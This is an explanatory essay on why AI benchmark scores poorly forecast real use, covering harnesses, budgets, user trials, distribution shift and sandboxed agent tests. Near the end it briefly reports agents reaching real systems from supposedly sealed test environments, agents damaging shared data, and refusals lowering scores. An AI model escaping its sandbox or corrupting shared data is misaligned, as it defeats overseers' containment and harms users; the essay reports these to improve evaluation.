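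Epoch AI counted these errors as wrong answers in this experiment, although it normally resolves them before publishing a score. Either practice can be right, because a researcher who wants to know what a model can do needs a score without the provider's faults, while a customer of that provider will encounter those faults. Epoch AI also found that providers served the newer model GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established ones. This matters because people most want to see scores for newly released models.

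The programming interface used to connect to a model can also affect its score. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and a widely used standard one. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Both companies are describing their own products, but independent testers who ignore these figures risk underestimating the models.

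A budget limits the time, text, money or number of attempts that a system may use. Its simplest effect is to stop a system before it has finished. Epoch AI notes that the larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) to do GPQA Diamond properly. Some providers set a lower limit, so Epoch AI excluded those providers from that comparison.

In the ARC-AGI-3 results, more reasoning effort does not always bring a higher score or a higher cost. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 24 points higher at max effort than at medium effort and cost about half as much, probably because a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer turns to finish it. With no reasoning effort, it scored twice as high as at low effort. A buyer therefore cannot safely guess the score at one setting from the scores at two others.

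### What the prompt supplies

Most benchmark questions come with all the information needed to answer them, but in an office, finding that information is often a large part of the job. Two attempts to test models on valuable professional work differ in whether they provide it.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations across nine sectors of the American economy. OpenAI selected occupations in which at least 60% of the component tasks involve no physical work. It built the test's tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, so they are probably realistic in subject and in the kind of document they ask for. But the research firm SemiAnalysis has criticized the test because the prompt supplies the details that the model needs, according to the business site Under30CEO.

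SemiAnalysis released a rival test in November 2026. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) cover eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. They leave out others, such as insurance and government, where they expect AI to earn less. Under30CEO describes a finance task in which the model works on a mock private equity deal, where a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The model must find the relevant facts in some 2,000 files, much as a junior employee would. The best model at launch scored 12% across all fields, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

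The two tests differ in too many other ways to attribute the low scores to the missing context. GDPx covers different fields, and its tasks have a default limit of eight hours. The Turkish technology site Tamindir reports in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* that SemiAnalysis ran models in their makers' own harnesses where possible. SemiAnalysis also thinks that safety filters lowered some of the scores. Without the three fields where the filters intervened, GPT-6 Astra would move from third place to first. The 14 firms that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI companies, so they have a commercial reason to show what models can't yet do.

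A cleaner experiment would run the same tasks twice, once with the facts in the prompt and once with the facts scattered through a company's files. Patwardhan and colleagues provide partial evidence, having found that models did better on GDPval when given more context, more reasoning effort, or a better harness. This supports SemiAnalysis's criticism on the direction of the effect but not on its size.

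The GDPx ranking also depends on what a buyer can pay. Tamindir gives an average cost of $51.41 per task for the winner, Claude Opus 5.5, and $16.29 for the runner-up, Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 10.9%. A firm with a limit of $20 per task would probably choose Gemini. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported on 26 November that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken first place, so the 12% describes the models of early November.

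### The user

In the GDPx finance tasks, the missing facts are in files that the model can open. When a person asks for help, some of the facts are in that person's head, and they may not know which ones matter. Ordinary benchmarks avoid this problem because the people who write the questions can include the relevant facts.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured its effect in a randomised trial led from Oxford. Bean also led the review of 445 benchmark articles. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until all three agreed on the right course of action, chosen from a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

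The trial recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and gave each of them one or two scenarios to treat as their own. Three groups each had to use a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), but could consult it as often as they liked. A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the conditions that had led them to it. Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the models the full text of the scenarios directly.

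| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people who used the models. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, compared with fewer than 44.2% for people who used them. There was no statistically significant difference between those people and the control group in choosing the right course of action.

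Information went missing at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, about 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full scenario. People then often left that condition out of their final answers, which lowered the rate by at least another 34 points. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

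Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out important information, and only seven of those people added symptoms later. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both a partial American telephone number and the Australian emergency line. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

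The fall from 94.9% to 34.5% probably overstates how much worse people did than the models alone. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours longer answers, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average. The question about what to do allowed only one answer, and the difference there was about 12 points. That is still a serious loss, especially since the models alone got nearly half of these questions wrong.

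A standard benchmark would not have revealed the problem. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, to match the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly exceeded the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did on the matching scenarios using the same model. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the benchmark questions while people using it scored below 20%.

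The trial took place between August and October 2024, so its results are weak evidence of how often people would succeed with current models. A newer model might ask better questions and give clearer advice. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether gains on medical benchmarks would carry over to real users. The participants also imagined their symptoms from a written description. Someone who had the symptoms could report details the description left out, but might also be too frightened to describe them well.

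A biology trial found a similar contrast between strong benchmark scores and modest help for people. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to work on practical tasks for eight weeks without human guidance. A random half had the internet and leading models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

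Nine successes are too few to show that the models were useless. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the separate tasks in an analysis devised after the trial, and estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The interval for that estimate, from 0.74 to 2.62, also includes 1, which would mean no effect. People with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Over the eight weeks, they became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

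Adding a person doesn't always reduce performance. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with a model often scored close to or above the model alone. One likely reason is that these tests were written questions, which a person can paste into the chat. The medical participants had to decide what to say, and the laboratory participants also had to carry out the advice by hand. So holding the user fixed probably matters least when the test question already looks like the message a user would send.

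### Simulated users

Testing with hundreds of people takes weeks, so developers often use a second language model to play the user. Tau-bench does this for customer service. The tested model has to handle requests that arrive over several messages, which a list of questions cannot reproduce.

Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with simulated patients instead of people to test how well the method works. They told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and had it consult one of the three models before answering the same two questions. This produced 300 conversations, ten for each combination of scenario and model.

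The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with 94.9% for the models alone, so the simulation reproduced more than half of the drop that occurred with real people. Simulated patients chose the correct course of action in 57.3% of cases, about as often as the models alone, while real people did so in less than 44.2%, so the simulation reproduced none of that drop.

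The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios would cause trouble. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on a scenario for choosing the course of action, real GPT-4o users scored only about three points higher, and the relationship was no stronger for the other two models. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. Real people varied a good deal within each scenario, while the simulated patients were nearly uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten or none chose the right course of action.

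This is one study with one simulator and one main prompt, and better simulators may exist. Prompting the simulated patient to forget symptoms or ask leading questions would presumably bring it closer to the transcripts, but deciding how often it should do so would require transcripts from real people. The simulator also becomes a new fixed variable. Epoch AI warns that the choice of user model can have a sizeable effect on a tau-bench score. Simulated users therefore seem useful for finding faults cheaply before a trial with people, but a good result with them is weak evidence that the trial would go well.

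### Comparison and forecasting

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a controlled test has to fix variables. If each developer chose its own harness, budget and prompts, a difference in scores might reflect the skill of the engineers who tuned the test rather than the quality of the model. Epoch AI makes this argument for standard harnesses, and the lack of one led to the confusion over Astra's 99.9%.

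The reply is correct about comparison. A tester who wants to compare models needs the same conditions for all of them, and those conditions may be quite artificial. But forecasting a model's performance in use requires the conditions of that use, even if no other model has faced them. Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and testing leading commercial products to find out how much current systems can do. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both of its harnesses.

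Yet a fair comparison may hold only for the circumstances in which it was made. The medical trial produced three different rankings of the same three models. Llama 3 was best at naming relevant medical conditions when it worked alone. In conversation with people, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often. But the people who used Command R+ named the fewest relevant conditions, and those who used GPT-4o named the most. Many of these differences are small enough to be chance, so the trial does not prove that the order really changes. Still, a hospital could not have chosen the best assistant for its patients from the scores of models working alone.

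Testing many configurations is expensive, which gives benchmark publishers a practical reason to stop at one or two. The twelve ARC-AGI-3 runs in the table cost about $358,000, and they covered only one model and varied only the harness and the reasoning effort. Testing every combination of five variables with three values each would take 243 runs.

A buyer has an easier task, because it needs to test only one value of each variable: the software, provider, budget and staff that the firm will use. Testing with real people can also cost less than expected. The medical trial paid its 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, not counting the doctors' and researchers' time. By comparison, a single run of Astra at max effort in the Standard harness cost $26,098.

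## Test data drawn from one distribution

A firm that tests an assistant with its own software, provider, budget and staff still has to decide which cases to test it on. Almost every benchmark assumes that the cases in the test and the cases in use are independent draws from the same distribution. The distribution is the same if each kind of case is as likely to come up in the test as in use. The draws are independent if knowing one case does not help predict the next. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, observe that essentially all empirical evaluation in machine learning depends on this assumption.

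If test cases and the cases a model meets in use come from the same distribution, held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on cases that played no part in building the model, is a sound estimate of accuracy in use. Suppose a model would be right on 80% of all the cases the distribution could produce. Each test case is then like a toss of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, so the share of correct answers approaches 80% as the number of test cases grows. Recht and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either side of the score.

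The argument requires no knowledge of how the model works, so it applies equally to a neural network, a set of hand-written rules and a person guessing. This helps explain why researchers in every branch of machine learning adopted it. But it also leaves the tester with no understanding of the model to rely on when the distribution changes.

### What can change

A case consists of an input, such as a chest X-ray, and a right answer, such as "pneumonia". The probability of meeting input x together with answer y can be split in two ways:

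p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y).

Here p(y | x) is the probability that y is the right answer to input x, and p(x | y) is the probability of seeing input x when y is the right answer.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, p(y | x), does not. For example, a hospital might start to X-ray more elderly patients, while any given image still calls for the same diagnosis. A diagnostic model's accuracy may fall if elderly patients' images are harder to read.

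Under label shift, the frequency of outcomes, p(y), changes but p(x | y) does not. For example, pneumonia becomes more common in winter, but each case looks as it did in summer. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of patients without pneumonia. Its accuracy is 90% however common the disease is. If half of the patients have pneumonia, 90% of its alarms are correct. If 5% do, then among 1,000 patients it raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 32% of its alarms are correct even though its accuracy is unchanged.

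Researchers often call a change in p(y | x), the relation between inputs and answers, concept shift. The same image now calls for a different answer, for example because the hospital has adopted a stricter definition of the disease. This is the hardest of these changes to notice because the incoming images may look the same as before, so only someone who checks the answers will find it.

The names for these changes vary between papers. For example, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses "subpopulation shift" for a change in p(y) and "mechanism shift" for a change in p(x | y). Checking which probability changes is safer than relying on the name.

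A change in the mix of cases can change a model's score substantially even if its accuracy on each kind of case stays the same. Suppose model A is right on 95% of common cases and 60% of rare ones. If 90% of the test cases are common, it scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. If the two kinds are equally frequent in use, it succeeds on 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%. Model B, which is right on 90% of common cases and 80% of rare ones, scores lower than A on the first mix (89%) but higher on the second (85%).

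| Share of rare cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.5% | 89% |
| 20% | 88% | 88% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 85% |

A buyer who knows the score for each kind of case can calculate the result for any mix. This is much more informative than the total variation bound, which would allow A's score to fall by up to 40 points here. But the result is less certain than the original score. If the test had 1,000 cases, only 100 of them were rare, so A's 60% is a rough estimate. The 95% interval is about 1.6 points either side of the original 91.5% and about 4.9 points either side of the recalculated 77.5%. The calculation also requires that the test included some cases of each kind and that someone recorded which were which.

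### Cases of an unknown kind

Reweighting the test data cannot help with a kind of case that is missing from it altogether. Image recognition researchers study this problem as open-set recognition. In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013) point out that almost all earlier experiments were "closed set", meaning that every class in the test was also known during training. In an open-set test, some images belong to classes the system has never seen.

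An ordinary classifier scores each label on its list and returns the label with the highest score. Dietterich's insect classifier had labels for 54 groups of insects, so it had to mislabel a leaf as one of them, however well it was trained on those groups. The held-out test could not reveal this problem because every specimen in it belonged to one of the 54 groups. If 30% of the objects in a net were of other kinds, a classifier with 90% accuracy on the 54 groups would correctly name only 63% of the objects.

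Scheirer and colleagues proposed a measure of how open a recognition problem is. It uses the number of classes that the system has to identify (target classes), the number it saw in training, and the number that may turn up in testing:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (testing classes + target classes)).

When the three numbers are equal, openness is 0. The insect classifier had 54 training classes and 54 target classes. If we treat each group as one species and add six unknown species to the test, openness is about 0.03. If the test includes all 1,200 freshwater species of the United States, openness is about 0.71, and with the world's 76,000 it is about 0.96.

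The measure is useful for comparing experiments, since a method that works at 0.03 may fail at 0.71. It is less useful for estimating the error rate in a particular stream, because it counts classes without accounting for how often they occur or how much they resemble the known ones. A single common species that looks like a member of the 54 groups could cause errors every day, while a thousand species that never enter the net would cause none.

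Adding a label for "other" only partly solves the problem, as Bendale (2016) explains. Developers can train a system to reject the uninteresting objects they have thought of, but they can't supply examples of every object they haven't. A system whose "other" class was trained on leaves and rubbish may still mistake an unfamiliar beetle for a familiar one.

A second approach is to have the system detect unusual inputs. Dietterich reviews experiments on this and finds it harder than one might expect. In one, a network learned 80 of the 100 classes in a set of small photographs called CIFAR-100 and was then tested on images from all 100. The researcher scored each method by how often it rated an image from a new class as more unusual than one from a familiar class, so guessing would score 0.5. Two standard methods for finding outliers scored 0.51 and 0.44. The best method scored 0.72 by simply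 flagging images for which the network's highest raw output was low.

Dietterich argues that such networks detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of strange ones. A network trained without elephants flags one as new because the elephant's head activates few learned features, not because the network detects the trunk. A network trained on elephants would therefore classify an elephant with wings as an ordinary elephant. Dietterich thinks broad training helps because a large model trained on almost everything people have photographed at least has the features to represent a new object.

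A language model isn't confined to a list of labels, so unlike the insect classifier, it can write that it doesn't recognise something instead of giving a wrong answer. But a multiple-choice benchmark in which one of four options is always correct cannot measure whether the model will do so when it should.

### Equal scores, different models

A model may also fail on new cases because it learned the wrong pattern and the test did not reveal this. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cows and camels. If the cows usually stand on grass and the camels on sand, the classifier may learn to recognise the background instead of the animal.

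Suppose that 99% of the photographs follow this pattern. A model that looks only at the background will be right on 99% of them. Suppose a second model looks at the animal's shape and also scores 99%. Testing both on a million more photographs from the same source would still give them about the same score. But on a farm where half the cows stand on sand, the first model would be right on 50% of the cows and the second on about 99%.

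D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the underlying problem underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Those models may behave differently on data from a different distribution, and which one training produces may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting values.

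D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which a misleading cue improves the held-out score. Stanford HAI describes an example of the latter from a 2019 study of chest X-rays. Many images of patients with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will do better on held-out images from the same collection, but may miss the newly arrived patients who most need a diagnosis. Choosing the model with the highest score therefore makes the problem worse. In an underspecified case, sound and unsound models score about the same on the held-out test, and a further test may identify a sound model that is just as accurate.

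To show that underspecification is common, D'Amour and colleagues repeated training processes of the quality used in commercial products, changing only arbitrary details such as the seed, and confirmed that held-out performance stayed the same. They then applied stress tests, which cover behaviour that the ordinary test does not. Some compared results between groups, such as patients with different skin types. Others used data that differed from the training data in a known way, or changed a feature of an input that should not affect the answer and checked whether the answer changed. The models' results on the stress tests differed from one another, which a simple mismatch between the training data and the new data would not explain, because it would have lowered every model's performance by the same amount. These differences appeared in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing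 and predictions from patients' records.

Such differences can be large. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained a range of models to detect tumours in Camelyon17, a set of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals, then tested them on images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on images from the new one. Guessing would achieve 50%, since each image either contains tumour tissue or does not.

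These models differed in design as well as in their random seeds, and the spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each, so luck in training cannot be the whole explanation. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the spread but did not remove it. Whatever the cause, a hospital choosing a product could have learned almost nothing from the 95% about which of these models would work on its own slides.

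Both studies used specialised models that are now several years old, so their results don't show how much current language models would vary in the same way. Models trained on far more varied data may pick up fewer misleading cues. But if two models get the same score on a test, that score gives no reason to prefer either one, however large the models are.

### ImageNet's second test set

Held-out scores can still help rank models after the distribution changes, although the Camelyon17 results might suggest they are useless. In the best-known attempt to repeat a benchmark, Recht and colleagues collected a set of 10,000 new images for ImageNet, now called ImageNetV2. The models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images but ranked in nearly the same order.

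| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

NASNet overtook PNASNet, but their original scores had been only 0.4 points apart. A straight line describes the whole set well:

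new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

For ResNet-152 this gives 66.7%, close to the actual 67.0%. But nobody could have known the line before collecting the new images. Without it, a user of the best model would have expected 83% accuracy and got 72%. Recht and colleagues compare the drop in accuracy to about five years of progress in the field.

Sampling error on the new images is about one point, far too small to explain the loss. Newer models lost less, so overfitting to the old images is unlikely to be the main cause. The remaining explanation is a real difference between the two collections, and a further experiment showed that a small change is enough to create one.

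Both ImageNet's builders and Recht and colleagues had asked paid workers to pick out the images that showed a given object. Nearly every worker picked some images, while only a majority picked others. From one pool of candidates, Recht and colleagues assembled three test sets that differed in how often workers had picked the images, and checked by hand that the labels were right. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set matched to ImageNet's selection rates, 3.2 points lower on images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points higher on the most frequently picked images. The same models' average accuracy on correctly labelled photographs from one source therefore varied by about 14 points depending on how often workers had picked the images, which few leaderboard readers would think to ask about. That range is at least as wide as the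 range in accuracy among all the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how the order could survive such changes. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the difficulties in a test set themselves follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

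Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

In the simplest case, all images are equally hard, so σ is 0. With μ = 0, classifiers with skills of 1 and 0.5 score 84% and 69%. If the images become harder, with μ = 0.5, the scores fall sharply to 69% and 50%. The more skilled classifier still scores higher, as it will on any test set that this model describes.

Recht and colleagues do not claim that this is the true explanation, but it shows that stable rankings depend on one number capturing a model's skill and one number capturing an image's difficulty. Models A and B in the earlier example do not meet this condition. A is better on common cases and B on rare ones, so no single number could describe either model's skill, and their order depends on the mix of cases.

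### Accuracy on the line

Two years later, Miller and colleagues examined how widely the pattern holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from older methods such as nearest neighbours to modern neural networks, and tested each on data similar to its training data and on data that differed from it. They then plotted the two accuracies against each other on a scale that stretches the ends, so the gap between 98% and 99% is wider than the gap between 50% and 51%.

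For many pairs of datasets, plotting models' accuracy on one against their accuracy on the other gives points that lie almost exactly on a line, a pattern researchers now call accuracy on the line. R², which is 1 if the line accounts for all of the variation, was 0.996 for ImageNet and ImageNetV2. It was 0.984 for satellite photographs, where the models were trained on images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. Changing the size of the model, the amount of data or the length of training moved a model along the line but not off it. In nearly all cases the line was not the one on which the two accuracies are equal, so accuracy changed between datasets even though the ranking of the models did not.

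Theory at the time gave no reason to expect this, since results like the total variation bound allow one model to gain while another loses. The regularity is therefore an empirical finding about the models and datasets people use, and it could fail for others.

The linear relationship between accuracy on old and new data did not hold for Camelyon17 or for images with added random noise. Photographs from wildlife cameras gave an intermediate result. Models pretrained on ImageNet followed one line, with an R² of 0.881, and models trained only on the wildlife photographs followed another much more loosely, with an R² of 0.536. Two models from different groups could therefore be equally accurate on photographs from the old cameras but differ in accuracy on photographs from new ones. This matters for comparisons between commercial language models, since each company trains on its own data.

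Moritz Hardt has built the most developed defence of benchmarks on evidence of this kind. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a dataset as large as ImageNet but as different from it as they could manage. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, with similar relative improvements. This tests designs rather than finished models, because each network was trained on the new data before being tested on it. The result is therefore more useful to a researcher choosing which design to develop than to a buyer who wants to use a finished model on unfamiliar data.

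Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that results transfer poorly to the real world. In an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts them all and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks because they replicate surprisingly well from one dataset to another, while accuracy figures do not, even when the datasets are similar. On this view, the field made real progress by using ImageNet to identify the better models, although nobody should have believed the accuracy figures.

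Hardt does not extend this claim to current language model tests. One reason is that the models are trained on huge collections of web text, which may contain much material resembling the test. A weaker model may rank higher because it was trained on more of this material. Hardt proposes training all the models on the same test-like material before testing them, which makes the comparison fairer but also changes the models.

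The other reason is that current benchmarks combine many tasks into a single ranking. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank over five tasks. Model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two, so A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6. Now a weak model C joins. It comes last on the three tasks that A wins, but finishes between B and A on the other two. A's average rank becomes 1.8 and B's remains 1.6, so B takes the lead although neither model's answers have changed. Averaging the scores themselves avoids this reversal, but then the order depends on how the benchmark's builders weighted the tasks. Hardt argues that more varied tasks make a ranking more sensitive to such irrelevant changes. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) presents him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

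### Where the line breaks

Some researchers doubt that accuracy on the line is reassuring, even for image classifiers. They worry about spurious correlations, which are cues like the chest tube that go with the right answer in the training data but not everywhere else. Relying on such a cue makes a model more accurate on familiar data but should make it less accurate on new data, so one might expect the models that do best on familiar data to do worse elsewhere. Since the opposite usually happens, many people concluded that spurious correlations are rarely a serious problem.

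Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the datasets are at fault. A test can expose reliance on a cue only if the cue becomes misleading in the new data. If the second hospital's patients with collapsed lungs also have chest tubes, a model that looks for tubes will do well there too. Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a change in the data would expose such a model, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They found that most leading datasets still show the line, and conclude that these datasets are poor tests of the weakness they are supposed to detect.

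This is a good reason not to infer from a collection of well-behaved datasets that the next deployment will be well behaved. It doesn't establish how many deployments resemble the chest-tube case. A change that leaves every cue intact may be a poor test of robustness but still be the change a particular buyer will face. According to Stanford HAI's account of the work, the usual approach works well most of the time. The buyer needs to know whether any cue is likely to stop working, which can't be determined from the average behaviour of public datasets.

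Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that the line can also hide failures inside a single dataset. They trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell images with a medical finding from those without, and tested them on a fifth collection of 71,433 images. Accuracy on the familiar images and on the whole new collection had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect positive relation. They then used a computer search to find a large group of new images on which the correlation was as negative as possible. On the 55,000 images it found, 77% of the new collection, the correlation was −0.60, so models that were more accurate on the familiar images tended to be less accurate on these.

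The relation can be negative on three quarters of the images and still be strongly positive overall. In a hypothetical example, moving from an older model to a newer one lowers accuracy from 72% to 70% on the larger group and raises it from 50% to 80% on the smaller. Overall accuracy then rises from about 67% to about 72%, because the large gain for a few patients outweighs the small loss for many, and the overall figure hides that loss.

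Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose the images with one set of models and measured the correlation with others, because a search through tens of thousands of images might find a negative relation by chance. Random selections of images kept the strong positive relation, and selecting the images that most models got wrong gave a correlation close to zero, so the chosen images were not simply the hard ones. The size of the groups also varied widely between datasets. In PACS, a collection of drawings and photographs, the search could find a clearly negative relation on only about 6% of the test images. A method that could produce such groups from any data should have done better there.

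The selected images are still an artificial group, since no hospital's patients are selected by which models misread their X-rays. But a real group of patients might overlap with it. There is some sign of this, because models that improved overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on those with an enlarged area around the heart. A clinic that mostly sees such patients could choose the model with the best overall score and get one of the worst for its patients.

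Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training data, combined with irrelevant features, can be enough to make accuracy on familiar cases negatively correlated with accuracy on new ones. A model that fits the data closely enough to learn the wrong labels may do well on familiar cases as a result, but worse on new ones.

Several methods try to detect these failures without marked answers by predicting a model's accuracy in a new setting from the inputs alone, for instance by checking how often different models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares such methods and reports that they fail on datasets where groups of cases differ by a strong spurious correlation, which is where a check is most needed. The same kind of prediction worked reasonably well within single categories, where that correlation was absent.

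### When a ranking carries over

A ranking is most likely to hold on new data when the gap between the models is large, the models had similar training, and the new cases are harder in much the same way for all of them. ImageNetV2 met these conditions almost perfectly. The ranking is doubtful if the models are strong on different kinds of cases, if a cue that some of them rely on is likely to be missing from the new data, or if the buyer's cases come mostly from a group that forms a small part of the test. It is also doubtful if it combines many tasks and the buyer needs only two of them, though the scores for those two tasks may still be useful.

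The original accuracy percentages, however, were wrong by more than ten points even for ImageNetV2, where researchers carefully tried to reproduce the original distribution. A user can estimate accuracy in a new setting from a known mix of cases or from a line like the one Recht and colleagues fitted, but both methods require graded answers from that setting or one very close to it.

A small set of labeled cases can be enough. Suppose a clinic labels 200 of its own X-rays and runs two models on them. On 30 images, the models disagree about whether there is a finding, and the model with the higher benchmark score is right on 22 of those. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time, so the clinic has fair evidence that the benchmark ranks the two models correctly for its patients. If the better model is right on 160 of the 200 images,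 the clinic can also estimate that model's accuracy at 80%, give or take five or six points, regardless of its benchmark score.

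## Test environments, automatic graders and fixed attackers

A clinic can estimate a classifier's accuracy from 200 of its own X-rays because the classifier's output doesn't change the X-ray. An agent that repairs software or issues refunds changes its surroundings, and people react to what it does. A forecast of its performance therefore depends heavily on the last two premises, about the environment and the grader.

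### Sandboxes

Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the files and programs that a task requires. This lets them run the same task many times from the same starting point without harming anyone. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 tasks, each based on a reported problem that one of 12 open-source Python projects later fixed. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check the agent's change.

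The sandbox contains no other people. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that contributors to open-source projects write reports and proposed changes for one another, often during long exchanges. An agent in the sandbox can't ask whoever reported the problem what they meant, and nobody else edits the same file while it works. The services in the sandbox don't change either. A copy of an online shop looks the same on every run, while the real shop may redesign its checkout page overnight.

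Actions in a sandbox also have no lasting consequences. Suppose an agent damages a shared customer list in one job out of every 100. In a test that restores the list before each job, the damage lowers the agent's score by about one percentage point. In an office where nobody notices the damage, the chance that the list is still intact after 100 jobs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Restoring the list keeps the test cases independent, which simplifies the statistics, but it hides the fault's most serious effect, which is lasting damage. Isolation can also fail. In 2026, several developers found that agents had reached real systems from test environments the developers had believed were sealed.

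An artificial setting can lower scores too. Besides CAPTCHAs and request limits, Kapoor and colleagues mention buttons and menus that agents struggle to operate, refusals under a model's safety rules, and infrastructure faults. A person could often clear such an obstacle quickly, but nobody can do so across hundreds of automated tasks, so the benchmark records a failure. Whether that failure should count depends on the planned use. A CAPTCHA will also stop an agent a company leaves running alone overnight, but it will barely delay one working beside an employee.

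OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail merely because of the operating system or Python version. Epoch AI uses only the 484 of 500 tasks that it has validated on its own machines, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. If the other 16 always failed on a tester's machines, a perfect agent would lose about three percentage points.

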